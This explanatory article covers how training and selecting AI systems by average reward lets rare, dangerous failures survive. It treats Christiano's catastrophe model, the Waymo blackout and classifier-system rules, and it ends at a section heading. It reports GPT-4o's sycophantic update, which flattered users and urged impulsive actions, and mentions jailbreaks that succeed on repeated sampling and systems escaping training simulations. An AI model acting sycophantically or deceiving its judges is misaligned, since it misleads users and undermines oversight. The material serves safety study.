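# Training and selecting AI systems for rare, dangerous scenarios that average reward hides

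## Average reward and rare scenarios: the basic quantities

Developers usually train an AI system, or pick one from several candidates, by its average score over many trials. The average is a good guide when every trial matters about equally and no single mistake does lasting damage, but it is a worse guide to rare situations where a mistake does great harm, because they contribute so little to the total. A self-driving car may meet a child running out from behind a parked van once in many thousands of trips, and a car that handles this badly can still have an excellent average. Researchers in machine learning, safety engineering and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend) have proposed ways to train, choose and test systems with such situations in mind, and their proposals share a small set of terms.

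### Policies, episodes and reward

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) defines it in the simplest way, as a function that assigns one action to each state the system may be in. A language model's policy instead assigns a probability to each possible response to a given text, so the same request can get different answers.

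An episode is one complete run of a policy, such as a car journey, a conversation or a software task. A grader, which may be a formula, another AI model or a person, gives the episode a number called the reward. A scenario is a kind of situation that an episode may contain, such as a road layout, a type of request or a fault in a tool.

Training by reward means running many episodes and adjusting the system's parameters to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. In selection, developers or an evolutionary algorithm produce several candidates, score each one over a batch of episodes and keep those with the highest scores, without changing any candidate's parameters. Developers often combine the two, as when a company trains several versions of a model and releases the best. In their standard forms, both methods increase the average reward.

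### Average reward and overall failure rate as sums

Suppose that every episode falls into exactly one scenario. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper from the field of risk analysis, make the same demand of their scenarios, and they add a category called "other" for everything that nobody thought to list. With such a list in hand, average reward is a weighted sum:

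average reward = Σ p(s) × r(s)

Here p(s) is the scenario frequency, the share of all episodes in which scenario s occurs, and r(s) is the policy's mean reward in those episodes. The overall failure rate has the same form:

overall failure rate = Σ p(s) × f(s)

where f(s) is the conditional failure rate, or how often the policy fails once scenario s has occurred.

The two sums are alike because a failure rate is itself an average. In the NASA presentation *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) define an indicator that equals 1 when a run ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and write the probability of failure as the expected value of that indicator. A developer who switches from maximising reward to minimising the number of failures has changed the grader, but each scenario still counts in proportion to its frequency.

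If a scenario occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes and a policy fails in 20% of those, it fails there in 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002 of all episodes, or 2 per 100,000. Over a billion episodes, the scenario occurs 100,000 times and the policy fails 20,000 times. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the policy never fails elsewhere, its average reward is 0.99998. Fixing the fault would raise the average by only 0.00002, while a change that adds 0.0001 to the reward in ordinary episodes would raise it about five times as much. A test of 1,000 episodes has roughly a 90% chance of never including the scenario.

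A billion episodes is a realistic number. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that language-model evaluations usually use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

### How rare, how likely to fail, how harmful

"Rare failure" can mean several things, and policies with quite different faults can have the same overall failure rate.

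| Scenario frequency | Conditional failure rate | Overall failure rate | Failures in a billion episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.02% | 2 in 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 2 in 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 100% | 2 in 100,000 | 20,000 |

In the top row, the scenario is common and the policy nearly always handles it. Ordinary training provides plenty of practice, and few errors remain. In the bottom row, the policy has not learned to handle the scenario. A handful of examples might be enough to teach it, but ordinary training hardly ever provides one.

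Training changes the conditional failure rate, while the scenario frequency depends on the world and on where people use the system. For example, a car rarely encounters black ice in Lisbon but often does in Oslo. The overall failure rate measured in one city may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in the other, even if the car drives equally well on ice in both.

For systems that work through long tasks, frequency and conditional failure may also be linked. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studies a language model that repeatedly calls a tool in an automated workflow, where the tool almost always works and then fails once. The experiment varies only the probability that the tool fails, keeping the task, model and surrounding routine fixed, and tests whether the model treats the fault as worth explaining or passes over it as part of the routine. Whether a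 threshold effect of rarity appeared depended on how the experimenters elicited the model's response, so it would be premature to assume that rarity alone weakens a model's reaction. Still, f(s) measured in a test full of faults may not equal f(s) after a thousand uneventful calls.

Neither p(s) nor f(s) measures harm. Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it would equate an improbable disaster with a frequent nuisance. They define risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of reaching or exceeding it. In their example of a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel, the probability that an accident exposes at least one person to the smallest dose in the table is about 12 in a million, and the probability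 for a dose a million times larger is about 1.7 in a million. A single accident rate would not show the second figure. Car makers who apply the safety standard ISO 26262 keep similar quantities separate. They rate a hazard by the severity of the possible injuries, how much of the time the vehicle is exposed to it, and whether a typical driver could still prevent the injury.

A developer can write severity into the reward. If the penalty for one failure in the worked example were 50,000 units instead of 1, the expected loss would be a full unit per episode, which is enough to matter in the average. But someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and only 2 episodes in 100,000 incur it, so a modest batch of episodes will usually show no loss and occasionally an enormous one.

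In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when the plain average is good enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that they can collect new data and retrain the system before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible. His formal version uses three quantities: ρ, the largest loss a single decision can cause; k, the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up; and T, the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, on the order of ρ × k × √T. With ρ and k both equal to 1 and a million decisions, that is about 1,000 units, or a thousandth of a unit per decision. If a single decision can cause a loss of a million units, the bound is a billion, which is more than everything at stake and so guarantees nothing.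 A situation can also deteriorate in thousands of small steps that nobody understands, so Christiano does not claim that low stakes make a system safe. He treats the handling of catastrophes as a separate half of the alignment problem.

### Recognisable scenarios and random outputs

A language model's policy assigns probabilities to responses, so a failure can be rare even in an ordinary situation. Jones and colleagues measure the chance that a newly sampled response to a particular query shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability.

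Imagine two models. Model A fails every time on one query in a million and never on the rest. Model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any query whatever. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For a million randomly drawn queries, this comes to about 63% for either model. Failure counts don't distinguish the two models, but the models need different fixes. Anyone who finds the bad query for model A can repeat it, work out what is special about it, look for similar queries and train on them. Repeating a query that made model B fail will almost certainly produce a harmless answer. Since model B's failures aren't tied to a recognisable situation that could be oversampled, a developer has to make the model more reliable on all queries or check its outputs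 before they take effect.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Jones and colleagues found that many queries had small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, below 1 in 100. Some of these queries were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. A jailbreak that seemed not to work sometimes produced useful instructions after enough repetitions. The researchers therefore report the share of queries on which the model fails routinely separately from the aggregate risk from one random output per query. The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query looks dangerous, because low probabilities add up over a large deployment.

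### The model of learning with catastrophes

Christiano stated the problem formally in *Learning with catastrophes*, first posted on 28 May 2016. He defines a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to accept even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. The reward does not account for catastrophes, and a separate judge, which Christiano calls an oracle, decides whether a transcript is catastrophic.

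Before the agent acts in the real world, its trainers may consult the oracle as much as they like, including on invented transcripts. They cannot consult it while the agent is acting, because there is no time for a review. In the batch version of the model, the agent first goes through many training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its later performance counts. The two measures of that performance are the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward provided that none occurs.

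With unlimited access to the oracle, the solution is simple. Before each real episode, the trainer searches every possible environment for one in which the agent behaves catastrophically, adds the resulting transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until the search finds none. Christiano notes that this process converges if the underlying learner is competent, but that the search is exponentially large. He suggests replacing the exhaustive search with an adversary that learns to find catastrophic cases. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, later tried this general kind of training on a language model whose task was to write text in which nobody gets injured.

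Jessica Taylor had a related idea that makes the saving from such a search explicit. A post called *Online Learning 2* works it out as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines: in the statement that Mohri, in *Bandit Problems*, gives to students, a gambler must decide which of K arms to pull to collect the most reward over a series of trials. In Taylor's version each arm is a candidate policy, and pulling it means watching what that policy does on some input. The payoff of candidate i on input x is

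R(x, i) − C(x, i) / τ

where R is the reward, C the risk of catastrophe and τ the risk tolerance, a very small number. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe cancels a million units of reward. During an exploration phase the learner may pick catastrophic candidates and see the consequences, because the choices are simulated or human overseers merely evaluate them. Then it must commit to one candidate for deployment.

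A learner that draws its inputs at their natural frequency needs a number of trials proportional to

K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

where b is the largest possible reward, ε the permitted gap from the best candidate and δ the permitted chance of missing that target. The term 1/τ makes this hopeless. Taylor's learner also draws inputs from a guess about where each candidate is likely to be catastrophic, corrects for having oversampled them, and caps the penalty. The guess may be poor, as long as it never underestimates the probability of a dangerous input, relative to other dangerous inputs, by more than a factor a. The requirement then becomes

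K × (b + a(ε + b))² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

and τ has dropped out. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, τ = one in a million and a guess that is off by a factor of 100, the guided learner needs about 80 million times fewer trials, constant factors aside. The cap does no harm to the result: the post proves that a candidate within ε of the best on the capped score is also within ε of the best on the true payoff.

These results rest on strong assumptions, which the post describes as tricky to meet. Someone must know the distribution of inputs in deployment. The guess about dangerous inputs must contain its "grain of truth" for every candidate. Exploration must be harmless, which it isn't if a system can escape its training simulation. The observer must recognise a catastrophe on seeing one, but Christiano concedes that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge.

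Both models also assume that a perfectly safe option exists. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle judged by outcomes alone, and the environment could do anything, some environments would produce a catastrophic outcome whatever the agent did. Christiano's definition partly answers this objection, since it calls a transcript catastrophic only when the agent made a terrible decision on observations it could fairly be expected to handle. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, a follow-up to the bandit post, drops the fixed distribution of inputs and lets the learner mix exploration with deployment. It still assumes a safe option, but acknowledges that this is a problem for systems such as a self-driving car in traffic, which cannot avoid disaster by doing nothing as many other systems can.

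Later theory has concentrated on learning without a separate, harmless exploration phase. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, showed that in general a learner that can consult a mentor either does so constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that training only in a laboratory, where every error is recoverable, is not enough, because a sufficiently general system will meet unfamiliar scenarios once it is in use. Their algorithm asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar states. Its average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking both fall towards zero over time, given standard learning assumptions and the assumption that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

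### Two tasks

To make a system safer in a rare, dangerous scenario, a developer needs to change what the system is trained on or selected for so that the conditional failure rate in that scenario falls, even though that rate barely affects average reward. The developer also needs to measure the failures that remain. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides this measurement into finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, which is the figure that matters for acceptance and certification.

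## How averaging lets rare failures survive training and selection

A rare, dangerous fault can survive because the test never includes the scenario, because the score counts the failure as a small loss, or because reward training corrects a failure more slowly as it becomes rarer. The right fix depends on the cause. For example, a longer test helps when the scenario is missing but does not correct a score that understates the harm.

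### Tests that never include the scenario

Suppose a developer has to choose between two policies. Policy A earns 0.900 in every ordinary episode but loses 100 in a scenario that occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes. Policy B earns 0.895 in every episode, whatever the scenario. Their true averages are

A: 0.9999 × 0.900 − 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.890

B: 0.895

so B is better even by the plain average. The developer runs each policy for 1,000 episodes. A test of that length misses a scenario this rare about 90% of the time, and A then scores 0.900 and wins. If the scenario turns up once, A's average drops to about 0.799 and B wins easily. Over many repetitions of the test, A's scores would average out to the true figure, but a developer normally runs it only once.

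Longer tests help, but slowly. A still wins about 37% of the time with 10,000 episodes and about 3% with 100,000. Adding candidates makes the problem worse. If the developer compares B with 20 policies like A, each with its fault in a different scenario, about 18 of them will show no fault in a 1,000-episode test. Picking the highest score then almost always selects a faulty policy.

Chance affects training too, because each update depends on a sampled batch of episodes. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, distinguish ordinary driving from critical events such as crashes and near misses. The critical events hold the useful information, while the contributions of ordinary driving to an update cancel out on average. They show that an update estimated from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that counts only the critical events, where ρ is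 the share of critical events in the data. If one event in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. The result assumes that ordinary and critical events typically make contributions of the same size, which Liu and Feng consider realistic mainly at the start of training.

A good performance record can also miss a scenario because it covers episodes one at a time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally to ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

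Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

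The San Francisco County Transportation Authority gave a harsher account. After a hearing in March 2026, it reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. It counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars in the area.

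A queue shows how a procedure that works well on average can fail like this. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so a car that asks for help after half an hour has 300 requests ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car. The car may drive equally well at both rates, and a test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem.

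Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and such gridlock may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car as independent, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A good record over single crossings and small outages hid a failure that occurs only when many cars need help at once. Waymo has not published the tests behind its confirmation procedure, so we can't tell whether the company chose it for a high average score. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that a whole area has lost power, so that they request help less often.

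### Scores that understate the harm

Now suppose that the grader never takes off more than 1 unit, however bad the outcome. Policy A's exact average becomes

0.9999 × 0.900 − 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 0.8998

which is higher than B's 0.895. A developer who tested both policies on a billion episodes would choose A with great confidence. In this example A stays ahead as long as the score counts the failure as a loss of less than about 49 units.

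Caps like this are easy to introduce by accident, because many graders use a fixed scale. A thumbs-down from a user counts the same whether the answer was dull or dangerous. A developer can fit a loss of 100 onto a scale from −1 to 1 by dividing all rewards by 100, but this shrinks the difference between A and B in ordinary episodes from 0.005 to 0.00005. Even slight noise in the grader's scores will make that difference hard to detect.

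OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests before the launch. Evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, aggregate figures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update on the basis of the favourable figures.

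The training reward had a similar gap. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The main problem here was that a user who enjoyed hearing that a reckless plan was brilliant might well give the answer a thumbs-up, so a larger A/B test could have made the update look even better. The number of test episodes mattered less, because sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within two days of the full release. OpenAI gives no figure for how many people, if any, came to serious harm. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and at that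 scale harm to one user in a million would mean 500 people every week. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good.

### Training signals that fade

Even if the tests include the scenario and the score reflects the full harm, training by reward loses its grip on a failure as the failure becomes rare. A small model shows why. In a scenario of frequency q, a policy fails with probability p, and success earns D more than failure. Training can adjust a single number, the log-odds of failure:

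θ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The failures lower average reward by q × D × p. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reward, change each parameter in proportion to its effect on average reward. With a learning rate of η, each update therefore changes θ by

−η × q × D × p(1 − p)

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the change in p is

−η × q × D × p²(1 − p)²

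For small p, the last factor is close to 1, so p falls at a rate proportional to q × D × p². The rate depends on p² because changing θ hardly changes p when p is small, which slows learning in two ways. There is little reward to gain, so the update to θ is small, and each change in θ also has little effect on p.

It follows that 1/p grows by the same amount at every update:

1/p after t updates ≈ 1/p₀ + η × q × D × t

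where p₀ is the failure probability at the start. Bringing p down from 1% to 0.1% means raising 1/p from 100 to 1,000. Bringing it down from 0.1% to 0.01% means raising 1/p from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes ten times as long. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model gives these figures:

| Scenario frequency (q) | Reward gap (D) | Updates from 1% to 0.1% | Updates from 0.1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
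| Every episode | 1 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 90 million | 900 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 900,000 | 9 million |

Learning is faster when the penalty is larger or the scenario comes up more often, but each tenfold reduction still takes ten times as long as the one before.

The model is a special case of the setting that Mei, Xiao and colleagues studied in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), where the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state. The training signal for an action is proportional to how often the state occurs, how likely the policy is to take the action there, and how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. The researchers proved that the gap between the policy and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. They also proved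 that plain policy-gradient training with a learning rate of at most 1 cannot beat that rate, even when every update uses the exact gradient. If the training data leave out a state, its signal is zero and the policy may never improve there.

The starting policy also affects how long training takes. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions were worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy began by choosing them with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it came close to the best policy within 100 updates. When it began with 1%, 5% and 94%, it drifted towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

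Real training relies only on samples, which usually makes the problem worse. In the table's second row, once p reaches 0.1%, the policy fails in one of every ten million episodes, so most batches contain no failures. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard methods directly lower the probability of a bad output only when they sample it, so they correct it less and less often as training succeeds.

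Several of the model's assumptions can fail, sometimes in ways that help the developer. For example, the learning rate need not be fixed. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that the slow pattern holds for any constant step size, but also gives a rule for adapting the step size that makes improvement much faster, with each tenfold reduction in the gap to the best achievable reward taking roughly the same number of updates. Mei and colleagues get a similar speed-up from entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, but training then converges towards a policy that still fails occasionally. In the two-outcome model, with a reward difference of 1 between the outcomes and a bonus weight of 0.1, the failure probability would settle at about 1 in 22,000.

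These proofs concern small, idealised problems, and it isn't clear how far they carry over to large neural networks. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the training signal for an input nearly disappears whenever the model's responses to it all earn about the same reward, even a poor one. Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts step sizes automatically, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the update for the whole batch, so an input with a weak signal still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

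This theorem also covers a policy that fails almost every time. In the formula above, the factor (1 − p)² makes learning as slow when p is near 1 as when it is near 0. In three of the seven datasets of a language benchmark, Razin and colleagues found many inputs whose reward was poor on average and barely varied. They used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small by current standards. The remedy that worked best was supervised fine-tuning on good answers before training by reward. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs was enough for later training by reward to reach 96% of what it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

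Demonstrations reduce a failure more slowly when it is already rare. In the two-outcome model, a supervised update changes θ in proportion to q × p, without the factor 1 − p. The update is therefore largest when the policy nearly always fails, but once p is small, the failure probability again falls at a rate proportional to p².

The most important assumption is that only the rare scenario trains θ. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training in common scenarios can correct behaviour in rare ones. If half of all episodes trained θ in the right direction with the same reward gap, the failure rate in a scenario that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would shrink about 5,000 times as fast as it would from the rare scenario alone. Shared parameters can also make the rare failure more likely, as they would if the choice that causes it earned 0.1 more than the alternative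 in 1% of ordinary episodes. With D equal to 1, the pull on θ from those episodes would be ten times as strong as the opposing pull from the rare scenario.

### Failures from combinations of subsystems

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that fixing failures as they occur eventually stops working when most of the danger lies in a large number of rare events. Its first example is a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. Claims reach about $5 million once a year and about $25 million once a decade, and they keep rising without limit over longer periods, fast enough that the expected loss is infinite. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent fires of that sort. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of the fires, but the expected loss is still infinite, and most of the fires that could have served as warnings no longer happen.

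Commenters objected that no insurer can lose more than the total value of its policies, so the expected loss is finite. The post's author agreed that real losses are bounded and that the difficulty is usually the combined frequency of many unrelated faults, with the risk of human extinction as an exception.

The post's second example, a self-driving car, supports that argument. Engineers fix the simple faults first, and the remaining ones arise when about half a dozen subsystems interact in an unforeseen way. For a car with 100 subsystems, the post gives 100⁶, or a trillion, places where such a fault could occur, but this figure counts the same six subsystems in every order and allows repeats. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, and checking them all at one a minute, day and night, would still take more than 2,000 years. If the risk were spread evenly over the sets, fixing 10,000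 of them would remove less than a thousandth of one per cent of it. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update describes a small example of the same problem, in which the individual changes had passed their tests but combining them caused trouble.

Fixing failures one by one works well if a few hundred recurring mistakes account for most accidents, but less well if the risk is spread evenly over many possible failures. One commenter replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that actual failures look more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Another argued that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold, which varies by field, and that testing and repair can get some products below it. Large technology companies build very complex software this way. The author answered that such software is full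 of bugs, and that the companies would have gone out of business if even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody.

At the time of the discussion, a commenter described self-driving cars as illegal. Waymo now reports tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day in California. So the cars reached the road despite the long tail, but it is unclear from this how much of the progress came from individual fixes and how much from better general driving.

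General competence is the more promising way to deal with the number of possible combinations, because one broad ability can cover many of them. In the post's example, human drivers have a backup rule of not hitting things, which works even when they can't tell what the thing is. A car with the same ability would avoid the woman with the bicycle however it classified her, as well as many obstacles that no engineer had listed. One commenter argued more generally that an AI system that generalises well should also do well in rare situations, or at least learn from them as they occur.

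The author and the commenter disagreed about how far this goes. A system's abilities might generalise well while its grasp of what people want generalises badly, in which case it would skilfully pursue the wrong result in an unfamiliar scenario. The commenter thought this possible but found the long-tail argument much less convincing for goals, since people can often explain a task to one another and have it done with few mistakes. The author thought there was a strong chance that general competence would be enough in practice, but added that nobody has a decent model for predicting when it would fail.

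## Grading a component only where it acts

Many systems leave rare situations to a separate component. A robot may have a fallback controller that takes over when a sensor fails, and a chatbot may have a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The system's average reward gives developers little evidence about such a component, because the component is inactive in most episodes. Grading it only on the episodes in which it acts makes its faults much easier to detect, though this score has its own biases.

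### Two scores for one component

Suppose a component acts in a share q of all episodes. Its contribution to the system's average reward is

contribution = q × (mean reward when it acts − mean reward in the same episodes without it)

Its conditional score is the mean reward in the episodes in which it acts, with no factor of q and no comparison.

Suppose a fallback controller takes over in 1 of 10,000 episodes. A good version earns a reward of 0.9 in those episodes and a poor version earns 0.2, so replacing the poor one raises average reward by 0.0001 × 0.7 = 0.00007. If rewards vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1, a developer would need to run each version for about 16 million episodes before the difference reaches twice its standard error.

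The conditional scores differ by 0.7. Even if rewards vary more in emergencies, with a standard deviation of 0.3, this difference is about five standard errors after ten activations of each version. Observing ten activations takes about 100,000 ordinary episodes, or ten episodes if the developer can trigger the fault on purpose.

Conditional grading helps training in the same way. In the earlier model of fading training signals, each update shrank in proportion to how often the scenario occurred. Averaging the update over only the episodes where the component acts removes that dependence, although the update still shrinks as the component's own failures become rarer.

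### Rules that compete on average reward

Researchers of learning classifier systems met this problem decades ago. Such a system is a population of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action", and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the successful ones. A condition is a string such as 1#1, where # matches anything, so the rule applies to the inputs 101 and 111. John Holland introduced the framework in 1976 (Bull, 2014, *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*).

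The Pittsburgh-style branch of the field evolves and scores whole rule sets, so a rule that seldom acts affects its set's score about as little as the fallback controller affects average reward. The Michigan-style branch gives each rule its own fitness, so its researchers had to decide what that fitness should measure.

The first implementation, which Holland built with Judith Reitman in 1978, sharply reduced a rule's fitness when the reward was lower than the rule had predicted. Holland's 1980 revision dropped this emphasis on consistency and gave each rule a single number, its strength, which tracks the average credit the rule earns. Bull considers this perhaps the most significant difference between the two designs.

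A made-up example of a warehouse robot shows what can go wrong. In 9 of 10 visits to an aisle, the way is clear and driving on earns 1,000. In the other visit, a person is in the way, so driving on earns 0 and stopping earns 100. The table lists four rules the system might contain. The last column gives the average distance between a rule's reward and its own prediction. This distance does not affect the rule's strength.

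| Rule | Applies when | Action | Average reward | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Always | Drive on | 900 | 180 |
| Specialist | Person in the way | Stop | 100 | 0 |
| Clear-aisle rule | Aisle clear | Drive on | 1,000 | 0 |
| Warning rule | Person in the way | Drive on | 0 | 0 |

When a person is in the way, the general rule and the specialist both apply. The general rule has nine times the specialist's strength, all earned on visits when nobody was there, so it overrides the specialist and the robot drives on. Strength also determines which rules reproduce, so the specialist leaves few offspring.

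Holland hoped that specific rules would outbid general ones in important situations. In his system, a rule's bid for control is proportional to its strength multiplied by its specificity, the share of positions in its condition that aren't #. If the general rule specifies half the positions and the specialist specifies all of them, the general rule outbids the specialist by a ratio of 450 to 100. The system chooses at random in proportion to the bids, so the robot stops about 18% of the time.

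Tim Kovacs named such rules strong overgenerals. They are too general because they recommend the wrong action in some states, and strong because they beat the correct rule there. In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, Kovacs (2004) calls them the Achilles' heel of strength-based systems and traces them to biases in the reward function. The warehouse reward function is biased because a correct action earns 1,000 in one state and only 100 in the other. If stopping for a person also earned 1,000, the specialist would have a strength of 1,000 and beat the overgeneral rule.

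An earlier chapter, *Strength or Accuracy?* by Kovacs (2000), shows that any non-trivial multi-step task has this kind of bias, even when the designer did not intend it. The value of a correct move depends on its distance from the goal. If the goal is worth 1,000 and future reward loses 10% of its value per step, the correct move just before the goal is worth 1,000, and an equally correct move 22 steps earlier is worth about 100.

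Dangerous situations probably have the same bias, because the best available action often only limits the damage. An emergency stop spoils the trip even when it is the right choice. A designer can compensate with a large penalty for driving on, but the penalty must grow as the situation becomes rarer. If a person is in the way on one visit in ten, the penalty must exceed 8,000 to bring the general rule's strength below the specialist's. At one visit in 10,000, it must be about 9 million.

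### Fitness from accuracy: the XCS algorithm

Stewart Wilson's XCS, published in 1995, is an algorithm that breeds rules according to how accurately they predict their reward, regardless of its size. A rule that reliably predicts a reward of 0 is as fit as one that reliably predicts 1,000.

1. XCS collects every rule whose condition fits the current state. This is the match set. If the set recommends too few different actions, XCS creates new rules to fill the gap.
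2. For each action, it averages the reward predictions of the matching rules that recommend it, giving fitter rules more weight. It then takes the action with the highest prediction or, usually in half of its training trials, a random one.
3. The matching rules that recommended the chosen action form the action set. Only they learn from the result.
4. When a reward R arrives, each rule in the action set updates its estimated error ε and then its prediction p, using a learning rate β:

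   ε ← ε + β × (|R − p| − ε)

   p ← p + β × (R − p)

5. XCS converts the error into an accuracy κ. A rule with an error of at most ε₀ gets κ = 1. Above that threshold, accuracy falls steeply, with the usual settings giving

   κ = 0.1 × (ε/ε₀)⁻⁵

6. It divides each rule's accuracy by the total for the action set, counting duplicate rules, to get the relative accuracy κ′. Fitness moves towards this value:

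   F ← F + β × (κ′ − F)

7. From time to time, the genetic algorithm picks two parents from the action set in proportion to their fitness and produces two offspring by recombination and mutation. If the population is full, XCS deletes rules from anywhere in it, preferring unfit rules and rules from crowded action sets.

In tasks with several steps, R also includes the discounted value of the best action available next.

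Reproduction inside the action set matters as much as the new fitness formula. In Holland's design, a rule for emergencies competes for offspring with rules for easy situations, where rewards are higher. In XCS, it competes only with rules that acted alongside it. Researchers call a group of states and the rules that act in them a niche. Lashon Booker had restricted reproduction in a similar way in 1982. Wilson first ran the genetic algorithm in the match set, then moved it to the action set in 1998 to avoid combining rules that had little in common.

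In the warehouse, the general rule predicts 900. It is wrong by 100 in nine visits out of ten and by 900 in the tenth, so its mean absolute error is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 900 = 180. With ε₀ = 1, its accuracy is about half a trillionth. The specialist always earns 100, so its error is 0 and its accuracy is 1.

These two rules recommend different actions, so they never share an action set. The general rule loses to the last two rules in the table, which also recommend driving on but predict the result exactly. Once those two rules dominate, XCS predicts 0 for driving on when a person is in the way and 100 for stopping, and the robot stops. XCS therefore has to keep accurate rules about bad actions as well as good ones, because a system that stored only its successes would lack the rule that predicts 0.

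### Where accuracy also fails

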